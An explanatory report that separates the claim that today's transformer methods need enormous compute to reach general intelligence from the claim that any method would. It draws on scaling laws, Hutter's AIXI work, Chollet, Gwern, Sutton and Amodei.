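# Does general intelligence need enormous scale, or do only today's methods need it?

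## Two claims that both say "AI needs scale"

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often say that general intelligence needs enormous scale, which can mean two things. One is that today's neural networks, trained with current methods, can reach general intelligence only if they are very large and use a great deal of data and computing. The other is that no machine of any design could get there with much less. This report calls the first, narrower claim the current-methods claim and the second the any-method claim.

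Assessing the claim that AI needs scale requires definitions of scale and general intelligence. Here, scale means the amount of a specified resource that a system uses: its parameters, its training data, the computation used to build it, its memory, or the computation used each time it runs. General intelligence means the ability to learn and carry out about as wide a range of tasks as a capable human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, instead uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A machine might meet one definition but not the other, and the scale it needed would depend on which definition it had to meet.

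People cite theorems about learning, measurements of large models and the falling cost of training as evidence that AI does or does not need scale. By the end, a reader should be able to judge which of the two claims any such evidence bears on, and how strongly.

### The method in use today

Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text that has been split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, in proportions that depend on what those tokens are. A feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

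Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition using numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, and whatever a model has learned is stored in their values.

Few developers still publish the details of a large model, but Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) gives most of them. The base model has 78 layers and represents each token with 6,656 numbers. It has 962 billion parameters, but only about 35 billion are active for any one token, because every second layer contains 512 alternative sub-networks and uses only 8 of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts.

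The parameters start at random values. The model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. Microsoft AI used a refinement of this method, called gradient descent, that adapts the size of the change for each parameter. The main phase covered 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million, or roughly 220,000 rounds of adjustment, on 8,192 processors. Microsoft AI then trained the model further on selected text, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts at a task are scored and the training makes successful attempts more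 likely.

### How much computing a training run takes

Researchers say "compute" for computing resources in general. Training compute, the quantity that matters most in arguments about scale, has a definite unit, the FLOP: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a transformer the count is easy to approximate. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass, which finds the direction of each change, costs about twice as much again. That makes six, the factor in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling:

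training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, finds that the factor is typically between 5 and 8 and also uses 6 as its baseline. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. Microsoft AI's main phase therefore took about 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or about 6×10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a mid-sized model for 2026. The largest runs probably used fifty to two hundred times as much compute, though these numbers are estimates. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which likely understates the real growth. Outsiders can still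 estimate training compute from the hardware and how long it ran, by counting operations as above, or, failing that, from the model's test results.

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public database of training compute estimates, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate for frontier runs, about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, compared with roughly 10¹⁷ for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That is an increase of about three billion times in fourteen years. One run of this size would use about 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as Estonia uses in four days.

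Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a higher figure. He estimates about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and 10 trillion parameters for the largest models of 2026, based on the chips that companies have for training and serving their models. No developer has published such a number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, though these totals cover the whole company and not any one model.

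So "enormous", when people say it of training compute today, means something like 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Scaling laws

Developers spend this much because the returns have been predictable. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Microsoft AI uses one of the simplest forms:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in training, usually measured in FLOP. E is a floor that extra compute never removes. A and α come from the fit, and α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. If α were one third, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, each halving of the part of the loss above the floor would take eight times as much compute, so two halvings would take sixty-four times the original amount.

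To get such a curve, Microsoft AI trains a "ladder" of models that share a design but differ in size, and holds the number of training tokens per active parameter constant. The smallest model has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters. Each design has its own curve, which the company uses to decide between designs. If a new model reaches a loss L′ with compute C′, the engineers use the old design's curve to find how much compute that design would have needed to reach L′, and divide that by C′. A result of 1.3 means that the old design would have needed 30% more compute. A variant with experts in every layer instead of every second layer scored 0.94, so the existing design could reach the same loss with 6% less compute.

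A scaling law predicts loss, which measures how well a model guesses the next token. It does not predict what a model can do at a given loss, and the equation above has no term for general intelligence.

### The two claims as a formula

Microsoft AI's ratio compares what two designs need to reach the same loss. We can state both claims by replacing the loss with general intelligence and allowing any method instead of the two designs.

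Suppose we measure scale by one resource, such as training compute. Let m be a method, meaning an architecture plus the procedure that builds or trains it, and let r(m) be the least of that resource m needs to reach general intelligence. If no amount is enough, r(m) is infinite. Let H be an amount that everyone in the argument would call huge, say 10²⁵ FLOP.

- Current-methods claim: r(m) ≥ H for every m that trains a transformer by gradient descent.
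- Any-method claim: r(m) ≥ H for every possible m. In other words, even the smallest r(m) is at least H.

The any-method claim entails the current-methods claim, because transformers trained by gradient descent are among the possible methods, and what holds of all methods holds of them. The entailment does not run backwards. Imagine that only two methods existed, the transformer with r(m) = 10²⁷ FLOP and some undiscovered algorithm with r(m) = 10²⁰. The current-methods claim would be true in that world and the any-method claim false, and it would make no difference that nobody had yet found the algorithm. (Both numbers are inventions for the example.)

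Any method that reached general intelligence without enormous scale would refute the claim that all methods need that scale. It would also refute the claim about current methods, but only if it were a transformer trained by gradient descent.

r(m) is defined as the least compute that works, so a successful run can only give an upper bound on it. A run that reached general intelligence with 10²⁷ FLOP would prove that r(m) is at most 10²⁷ for that method, and therefore that the task needs no more than that. Both claims assert a lower bound, that the task needs at least some amount. The size of a successful run can't establish this, because a smaller run might also have worked.

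Early electronic computers needed rooms full of valves, the glass tubes that did their switching. An engineer of the time who said that computers had to be that big would have been right about those machines but wrong about computing in general, as the transistor later showed. The example shows only that a claim can be true of current machines but false of the task, and it is no evidence about whether general intelligence needs enormous scale.

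### Necessary and sufficient

Both claims are about whether scale is necessary. Much of the writing on scale is about whether it is sufficient, meaning whether today's methods, given enough of everything, would produce general intelligence. In the notation above, scale is sufficient if r(m) is finite for transformers trained by gradient descent, whereas the current-methods claim is that r(m) is large. Someone can therefore be sure that scaling up will work without knowing whether a smaller system would work too. If transformers can never reach general intelligence at any size, r(m) is infinite. This satisfies the current-methods claim as written, but people who say that AI "needs scale" normally mean that scale would help.

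The best-known statement of the sufficiency view is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the essayist Gwern wrote in response to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. This doesn't rule out a much smaller network with the same abilities. Gwern asks in the same essay why anyone has to train large models when "small models provably exist with the same performance". His tentative answer is that a large network contains a vast number of small sub-models, one of which is likely to solve the problem well. If so, size makes it possible for training to find a good solution, but the solution itself may be much smaller.

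He contrasts this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributes to the AI company DeepMind. It holds that general intelligence will take the right algorithms, which researchers still have to invent piece by piece, and that the pieces will be extremely large and expensive by the standards of the time. Under this hypothesis, the expected route to general intelligence requires scale, but scale isn't enough because it can't make up for missing algorithms.

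Short slogans blur these distinctions. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote speech from June, includes the sentence "Intelligence is now a function of compute." The speaker had just said that exponential increases in computation lead to predictable advances in capability, so the most natural reading is that more compute brings more intelligence, which is close to claiming that scale is sufficient. A listener could as easily take it to mean that current methods need scale, especially given the word "now", or that intelligence inherently depends on compute and no clever design could do without it.

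## The resource, the set of methods and the kind of necessity

The formula r(m) ≥ H does not specify which resource r counts, which methods m ranges over, or what keeps a method from succeeding with less than H. That obstacle could be a theorem, a law of physics or only the fact that nobody has found a better way yet. Two people can agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether AI needs scale because they have made different choices about these three things.

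### Six resources

A system can be large in at least six ways. Its source code, the instructions that people write, may be long. It may store a lot of information, counting code, parameters and any database it consults. It may need a lot of working memory while it runs. It may also need a lot of training data, a lot of compute to train or a lot of compute to run.

Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 is large on most but not all of these measures. Its parameters take up about 1.9 terabytes at two bytes each, and its training took several trillion trillion operations. But running it takes only about 70 billion FLOP per token, two per active parameter. A single modern AI chip can do that in under a hundredth of a second, though its memory could not hold all the parameters.

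Designers can usually use less of one resource by using more of another, and if nothing limits the others the trade becomes absurd. For example, a table could list a good reply to every possible conversation of 1,000 tokens, and looking up a reply would take almost no computing. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

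A less fanciful example is a program with all of MAI-Thinking-1's parameters pasted into its source code as constants. The source code would take up 1.9 terabytes, but the program would behave just as the model does and need no training. So if "every method" includes every possible program, nothing a trained model can do requires any training compute, unless the claim also limits how much the program may contain at the start. Similarly, when engineers train a large model and then shrink it, the small model seems to need little training compute only if the large model's training is left out.

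### A short program that solves everything slowly

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an extreme case of small source code. The program solves any formally specified problem almost as fast as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved. The program's pseudocode fits on half a page.

The user supplies a specification, for example a slow program that is known to give the right answers. Three processes then share the machine.

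- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, and looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answers as the specification and takes at most t(x) steps on an input x. It puts each such p on a list with its time bound t.
- Process B also gets 10%. It works out the time bounds on the list for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
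- Process C gets 80%. It runs the current best program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time and switching whenever B has found a better program. When a run finishes, C prints the answer.

For every program p that process A could ever put on its list, the total time is at most

5·t(x) + d·(time to compute t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from process C. Its restarts can cost up to four times t(x) steps, and it has only four fifths of the machine. For a large enough input the first term swamps the rest, so the program is at worst five times slower than p.

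Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ operations, and a method from 1969 takes about n^2.81. Hutter's program, published in 2002, already multiplies large enough matrices within about five times the running time of any faster method, including methods not yet discovered, provided that the method's correctness and speed can be proved. This works because the list that process A goes through contains that proof.

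The constants make this useless in practice, because "large enough" matrices are too big for any computer ever to hold. If the shortest proof about p is L bits long, c is about 40·2^(L+1), multiplied by a further factor that grows with L². It grows this fast because process A finds proofs by trying every string, and each extra bit doubles the number of strings. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of text and too short for almost any real proof, c is at least 10³⁰² steps. That is more than 10²⁷⁵ times the number of operations in the training run of Grok 4. The other constant, d, grows in the same way with the length of p and of its time bound.

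Hutter suggests two ways to reduce the constants. A good theorem prover could replace the blind enumeration, and special proof formats that a machine can check exponentially faster might cut the constants to their logarithms. He calls the second idea speculative. He also notes that process A's work does not depend on the input, so a program that saves the list incurs c only once. The same operations would then look like training compute instead of running compute.

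A second theorem in the paper shows that, among programs that provably compute the same thing, one of the shortest is also one of the fastest, up to the same factor and constants. Longer code can save only a finite number of steps. But everything a person does in a lifetime also takes a finite number of steps, so for the tasks that general intelligence has to cover, the saving from longer code could determine whether a machine is usable.

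### AIXI

Hutter's program needs a formal specification, and he says it does not help with poorly specified problems. "Be about as capable as a human" is poorly specified. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proposes a precise version called AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If it knew how its environment worked, it could pick the action with the highest expected total reward. Since it doesn't, it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and picks the action with the highest weighted average total reward across those programs.

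This lets the agent learn from very little data. Suppose it only has to predict a sequence of bits that some K-bit program produces. That program starts with a weight of 2^−K, and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. Each wrong guess at least halves the total, because the agent drops every program that predicted the wrong bit, and those programs held at least half of the remaining weight. The program that produces the sequence is never dropped, so the total can't fall below 2^−K. The agent therefore makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. If the program is one megabyte long, the limit is about 8 million wrong guesses.

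No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to know what every possible program eventually outputs, including programs that never stop. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the stronger result that no program can even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. A program can do this for an agent that accepts choices within a fixed margin of the best. AIXI does not count as a method in terms of r(m), since no finite amount of computing is enough to run it.

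The theory's guarantees are weaker than the description suggests. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI never comes to act optimally under some choices of starting weights, though adding deliberate exploration can fix this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that, because of the constants in the theorems, the theory's advantage may appear only on very long sequences, and other methods may do better on short ones.

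Hutter's runnable version is AIXItl, which limits the length l and running time t of the programs it considers. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all strings up to a fixed length for proofs that a candidate's estimate is never too high. It keeps the candidates it finds proofs for, then discards those longer than l bits. In each cycle it runs every remaining candidate for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

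AIXItl's source code is tiny because it consists of a fixed part plus the limits l, t and the maximum proof length. If l were 3 million bits, t were 10¹⁵ steps and the proofs ran to 100 million bits, writing the limits down would take about 100 bits. Each cycle takes about 2^l·t steps, and the setup takes longer still. Hutter concludes that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl with suitable limits will too, "up to an (unfortunately very large) constant factor" in time. This holds only for programs whose good actions come with reward estimates that are provably not too high. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex, so AIXI's brevity does not carry over to runnable predictors in general.

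AIXI needs little data but unlimited computing, and Hutter describes the separation of these two resources as one of his main insights. He illustrates it with RSA, an encryption scheme. Someone without the private key can decrypt a message by finding the two prime factors of the public key. This rule is short, so AIXI would need very little information to learn it, but the factoring makes it extremely slow to carry out.

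Hutter also admits that AIXI has no sharp line between what its designers build in and what it learns. They could include special-purpose algorithms in its first observation, and it would then be "cheating" to say that the program contained none. Evolution raises the same difficulty. He allows that intelligence may be complicated, and that our genes may hold information that a short program would take too long to rediscover. In that case he would add the information from our genes or brains to the program, which would increase its total stored information even if the original code stayed short.

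### Ten thousand lines and a knowledge base

François Chollet founded the research lab Ndea and created the ARC puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. He believes general intelligence might be a codebase of fewer than 10,000 lines operating on a large knowledge base, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of his podcast interview with Y Combinator, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (27 March 2026). The interview has a chapter called "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?"

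Ndea is looking for the shortest symbolic model, in effect a small program, that explains a set of data. Gradient descent cannot find such a program, because a program's text does not change by tiny amounts as a parameter does. The lab is therefore developing a replacement called symbolic descent. Chollet expects the resulting models to need much less data and run more efficiently than today's, but he puts the chance of near-term success at about 10 to 15%.

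Whether such a system is compact depends on the knowledge base. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports on an earlier talk in which he described a design where neural networks extract reusable building blocks from massive datasets and store them in a growing library. For each new problem, a network suggests promising blocks and a search procedure assembles them into a program. The assembling code could be very short, but the library could be enormous and take a great deal of data and compute to fill.

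The number of lines depends on the programming language and on the libraries the code calls. Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, also depends on the language. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that switching languages changes this length by at most a constant. The constant is the same for every object, but it can be as large as the whole toolkit that one language includes and the other lacks.

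Short code can also be hard to find. Ten thousand lines of forty characters each are 3.2 million bits, and the number of bit strings of that length has nearly a million digits. That rules out a blind search like Hutter's, which is why Chollet's earlier design uses a neural network to narrow the search.

Engineers can already build a simpler system of this kind, a small language model that looks things up. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model has 2 billion parameters (4 gigabytes) and its database holds 10 terabytes of text. The system would use a seventeenth as much computing per token as MAI-Thinking-1 and store about five times as much information. Calling it compact seems fair if everyone has access to the same text, because nobody counts a library's contents as part of the person reading there. It would be much less fair if the database held worked solutions to the tasks in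 the test.

The table sets the four systems side by side.

| Resource | Hutter's program | AIXItl | Chollet's proposal | Small model with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | half a page of pseudocode | very short | under 10,000 lines | short |
| Total stored information | code and a growing list of programs | code and all surviving programs | code and a knowledge base of unknown size | about 10 terabytes |
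| Working memory | grows with the list | up to about 2^l programs in progress | unknown | a few gigabytes |
| Training data | none | learns as it runs | less than today's models, Chollet expects | enough for a small model |
| Training compute | impossible, if the proof search counts as training | impossible, if the setup counts as training | unknown | small |
| Running compute | impossible | impossible | low, Chollet expects | small |

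### Which methods count

The set of methods can be anything from one design to every conceivable program. Five sets come up in arguments about scale, from the narrowest to the widest:

1. today's transformers, trained by gradient descent
2. any neural network trained by gradient descent
3. any method that people could find in practice
4. any method that the laws of physics allow
5. any algorithm

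The current-methods claim covers only the first set, while "every possible" in the any-method claim could refer to any of the last three. Hutter's program and AIXItl are algorithms, so they belong to the widest set, but no physical machine could finish running them on any problem of interest. They can therefore refute a claim about all algorithms, but not one about all physically possible methods.

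The sets do not nest quite as neatly as the list suggests. Theorists have proved that gradient descent on a specially contrived network can imitate any efficient learner, so the second set, taken literally, includes networks that nobody would think of building. People who say that "neural networks" need scale presumably mean networks that an engineer might try.

Even among all possible algorithms, no single one is best at everything. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can compute its next guess and output the opposite, producing a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. *Solomonoff induction* concludes from problems like this that there can be no universal prediction method. This gives little reason to doubt that a compact general intelligence is possible, because it would only need to handle the range of tasks that a capable human can do, and humans don't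 predict every computable sequence either.

The two ends of the list are also closer than they look. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), training a huge network to predict internet text can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of the ideal predictor behind AIXI that improves with scale. Adding planning and search would then make it a general agent. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) approximates AIXI without gradient descent. Its agent predicts from recent history with a weighted mixture of simple models and plans by sampling possible futures instead of checking them all. It was the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run, and it did well in several unfamiliar environments.

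Even the narrowest set of methods has unclear boundaries. A mixture of experts such as MAI-Thinking-1 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so anyone who claims that transformers need a certain number of parameters has to specify whether that means all of them or only the active ones. Reinforcement learning still changes the parameters by gradient descent, but much of the training data now comes from the model's own attempts, so the claim that current methods need trillions of tokens of human writing is different from the claim that they need trillions of tokens in total.

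Search at the time of use makes it even harder to say which methods count as today's. The Decoder reports Chollet saying that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on the first ARC puzzles, while a version of OpenAI's o3, which adapts to each problem as it works, matched humans. Chollet interpreted o3 as a neural network guiding a search through programs written in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2024). If he is right, a transformer does all the computing, but the procedure around it belongs as much to the tradition of search as to that of scaling.

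In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a hybrid of a puzzle solver with no neural network and a purely neural one. The hybrid did better than either solver alone.

A workable way to separate current methods from others is by where a system stores what it has learned. A system counts as a current method if everything it has learned is in the parameters of a transformer trained by gradient descent, however many attempts it makes at each problem. This definition includes mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and o3, but excludes Chollet's growing library and the solver without a network. Other boundaries may be reasonable, but anyone making a claim about current methods should state which one they are using.

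### Mathematical, physical and practical necessity

Even when the resource and the set of methods are fixed, the claim that every method in the set needs at least H can be true for different reasons. Before 1969, every known method for multiplying two n×n matrices took about n³ operations, so in practice nobody could use fewer. A method that takes about n^2.81 operations then removed that limit. But no discovery will bring the count below n², because the answer has n² entries and any method has to write down every one of them.

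A claim of mathematical necessity needs a proof like that one, covering even methods that nobody has thought of. Physical necessity is weaker. No theorem rules out Hutter's program, which takes 10³⁰² steps to search for a proof, but no physical machine could carry them out. Practical necessity is weaker again, because it depends on who is looking, how long they have and how much money they can spend, and it can end as soon as one of them succeeds. Chollet's argument is partly about practical necessity. He thinks investors have put immense resources into one approach, and that the same money might produce comparable breakthroughs elsewhere, for example in genetic algorithms. If he is right, scale may seem necessary partly because so few people have looked for anything else.

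The kind of necessity depends partly on the set of methods, since a claim about all algorithms is normally mathematical. But a theorem may also apply only to a narrow set of methods, such as a proof that transformers trained by gradient descent need a certain amount of data for some task. And a claim about every method that people could find may rest only on decades of failed attempts. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, an essay about the structure of intelligence rather than its scale, gives a useful rule that a requirement counts as necessary only if any general intelligence would need it, not merely because humans have it.

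### A sentence to fill in

With the blanks made explicit, a claim that AI needs scale has this form:

> As a matter of [mathematics, physics, or practice until a given year and on a given budget], no [method in a given set] reaches [a stated bar] with less than [an amount] of [one resource] while staying within [limits on the other resources].

Here is a version of the current-methods claim:

> In practice, no transformer trained by gradient descent will reach general intelligence by the end of 2035, on a research budget of $100 billion, with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it runs. The training compute includes that of any larger model it learned from.

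And here is a strong version of the any-method claim:

> Mathematically, no algorithm can reach general intelligence with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute if it starts from at most one megabyte of code and data and uses at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it runs.

The amounts are only placeholders, but the limits matter. Without the megabyte limit, a program containing a finished model's parameters could refute the strong version, and without the limit on running compute, AIXItl might. A transformer that reached general intelligence on 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 would refute the first sentence. It would also refute the second if its code and starting parameters fitted into a megabyte, which is possible because a short program can generate random starting values. A proof that a suitable program exists would also refute the second sentence, even if nobody could ever find the program.

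## What defenders of scaling have claimed

In their best-known statements, defenders of scaling mostly claim that it will be enough for general intelligence, or that it gets better results than clever design. They rarely claim that general intelligence is impossible without it. Gwern, who has written one of the longest arguments for scaling, accepts that much smaller models could do the same work.

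### Gwern's strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, and took the model as support for his strong hypothesis that a scalable architecture will produce intelligence given enough size, data and compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and used an architecture that was already two years old. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

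The claim that enough scale will produce general intelligence means little without a rough estimate of how much is enough. Gwern makes this point by noting that AIXI also solves AI in theory, but on a computer bigger than the universe. He had long suspected that predicting text might be similarly impractical, working only with more text than exists or with models 100 orders of magnitude larger. GPT-3 changed his mind because its gains followed the predicted curve at a cost of a few million dollars.

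He also made an estimate, which he calls irresponsible. He assumed that GPT-3's error at predicting text was about twice a human's, followed the scaling law until the error had halved, and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, so the estimate is about 7×10²⁹ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4. The number is so large because loss falls very slowly with compute in the scaling law he used. It falls as compute to the power of −0.048, so halving it takes about 2^(1/0.048), or nearly two million, times as much compute.

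That is an estimate of what one design needs to match humans at one task, and Gwern didn't treat it as fixed. He expected the cost to fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038, because the price of a given level of performance was halving every 16 months. Part of such a fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change the number of operations. The rest comes from better algorithms that need fewer operations, which would be impossible if the task inherently took 7×10²⁹ FLOP.

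Under the weak hypothesis, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, people would still have to invent more than under the strong one, including modules that copy the mammalian brain. Once they had built a machine as capable as a rat, reaching human level would mostly take more of the same. Neither hypothesis rules out a small system with general intelligence.

### Why training might need size when the result does not

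Developers can already compress a large model by training a small one to imitate it, a procedure called distillation. Gwern mentions reductions to a hundredth of the size. He therefore has to explain why developers can't train the small model from the start.

Gwern argues that a large network contains many sub-models, each of which would fit the data differently. Some memorise pieces of the data or rely on superficial patterns. Training finds these first because they are the easiest to represent, which is why he calls neural networks "lazy". If the model, the data or the training run is too small, training ends with these sub-models, which reach a fairly low loss but lack the ability the developers wanted.

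Addition is Gwern's main example. He guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up, so with little data, memorising takes less space. Internet text contains far more sums than that, and storing them all would take so much space that at some point the general procedure becomes more compact, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. Gwern thinks something similar happened with learning from examples in the prompt. In his view, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was either too small for it or hadn't trained for long enough, and GPT-3 was large enough.

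Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network needs 20 bits to memorise one sum and 400,000 bits to represent the adding procedure. The procedure becomes the shorter solution after 20,000 sums. In an ordinary programming language the procedure might take only 1,000 bits, so a learner that looked for short programs would prefer it after 50 sums. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on how compactly the answer can be expressed, which depends on the method as much as on addition.

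In Gwern's account, size gives the network room for the right sub-model, varied data makes the shortcuts fail, and compute lets training continue past them. This assumes a neural network that starts from random values and finds easy solutions first. A method that searched directly for short programs would not have the same problem, though it might have a worse one, as Hutter's does. So if Gwern is right about the mechanism, it supports the claim that today's methods need enormous scale, but it is evidence neither for nor against the claim that every method does. He offers it as a suggestion about questions that researchers were still heavily debating.

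Gwern doesn't think transformers are special. "Even RNNs probably would've worked", he writes. RNNs, or recurrent neural networks, are an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. He thinks the advantage of transformers is mostly efficiency, since large recurrent networks cost much more to train and are harder to spread over many machines. He would presumably say that most neural networks need enormous scale, not only transformers. But he accepts that the choice of architecture changes how much computing a given result takes.

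Gwern comes closest to claiming that scale is necessary when he writes about the order of discovery. He says it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before." His best example is OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch, using the final code and everything its engineers had learned. After only 20% of the training, it beat the original 98% of the time. The engineers noted that they couldn't have started that way, because the lessons came from the long first run. Gwern scorns attempts to make small models without first building large ones, and says they look increasingly futile.

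This is a claim of practical necessity, in the sense of the previous section. On this view, somebody has to pay for the large system before others can build a smaller one. The Dota result is good evidence that a first attempt wastes a lot of compute. It doesn't show that nobody could have found the efficient version first, because it comes from a single project in which the same team made the first attempt and then the efficient version.

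### The Bitter Lesson

The other text that people most often cite for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about a thousand words by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing amounts of computation win in the end, "by a large margin". In his examples, researchers first built human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their systems, then lost to search or learning methods that used far more computation. He explains this by the falling price of computation. Researchers who plan for the computers available today prefer to build in knowledge, which helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way.

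Sutton's lesson is that methods with built-in knowledge perform better with little compute, and general methods perform better with a lot. He doesn't specify how much compute general methods need to overtake the others, or how much either kind needs to reach a given level of performance. His lesson could hold if both kinds reached general intelligence at 10²⁰ FLOP, or if neither did at 10³⁰. It also compares only two families of methods that people had tried by 2019, a much narrower set than all possible methods.

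In one passage, Sutton goes further and writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because the world they describe is complex, and that researchers should build in only the simple methods that can discover those contents. Taken literally, this means that any mind that understands the world well must store a lot of information, whatever method produced it and even if its source code is short. But the claim is about stored information, not training compute, and Sutton gives no amount. Chollet's short program with a large knowledge base would satisfy it.

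Sutton has since qualified his claim. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not hold for the next 70 years. Asked whether large language models are an example of it, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he added that people still need "fancy algorithms", as long as these improve with more computation.

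Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have also founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with today's memory chips, since storing that many parameters would probably use more than 20 watts by itself, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. MAI-Thinking-1 has about the same number of parameters, so a prominent critic of language models expects to need roughly as many parameters as they do, but very little power.

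Sutton and Javed base their case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so every agent has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. This applies to agents of any size, including humans, so it gives no minimum size for a system that copes with the world as well as a human does, though it may sound like an argument that intelligence has to be large.

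### What the heads of AI companies have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, asked him what the scaling hypothesis amounts to now that companies also scale up reinforcement learning, and Amodei said that he still held the same view. Cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, in his opinion, and only a few things do. As he recalled the list, they are:

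1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or getting a reward for reaching a goal
6. normalisation
7. conditioning, which together with normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network stable

Of the seven factors Amodei lists, only compute, data quantity and training time are amounts. The other four describe what to train on, what to reward and how to keep training stable, and developers have to get these right before more compute helps. Amodei claims that once they do, scale is enough to produce "a country of geniuses in a data center," and he puts the chance of this happening within ten years at 90%. About half of his remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars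 or writing a novel. The other half concerns outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories.

Amodei's remark about cleverness could support a stronger conclusion, though he doesn't draw it in the interview. If no technique makes much difference, then any method researchers are likely to find will need about as much compute as today's, and scale is necessary in practice. That conclusion depends on how much compute new techniques save, which researchers can measure.

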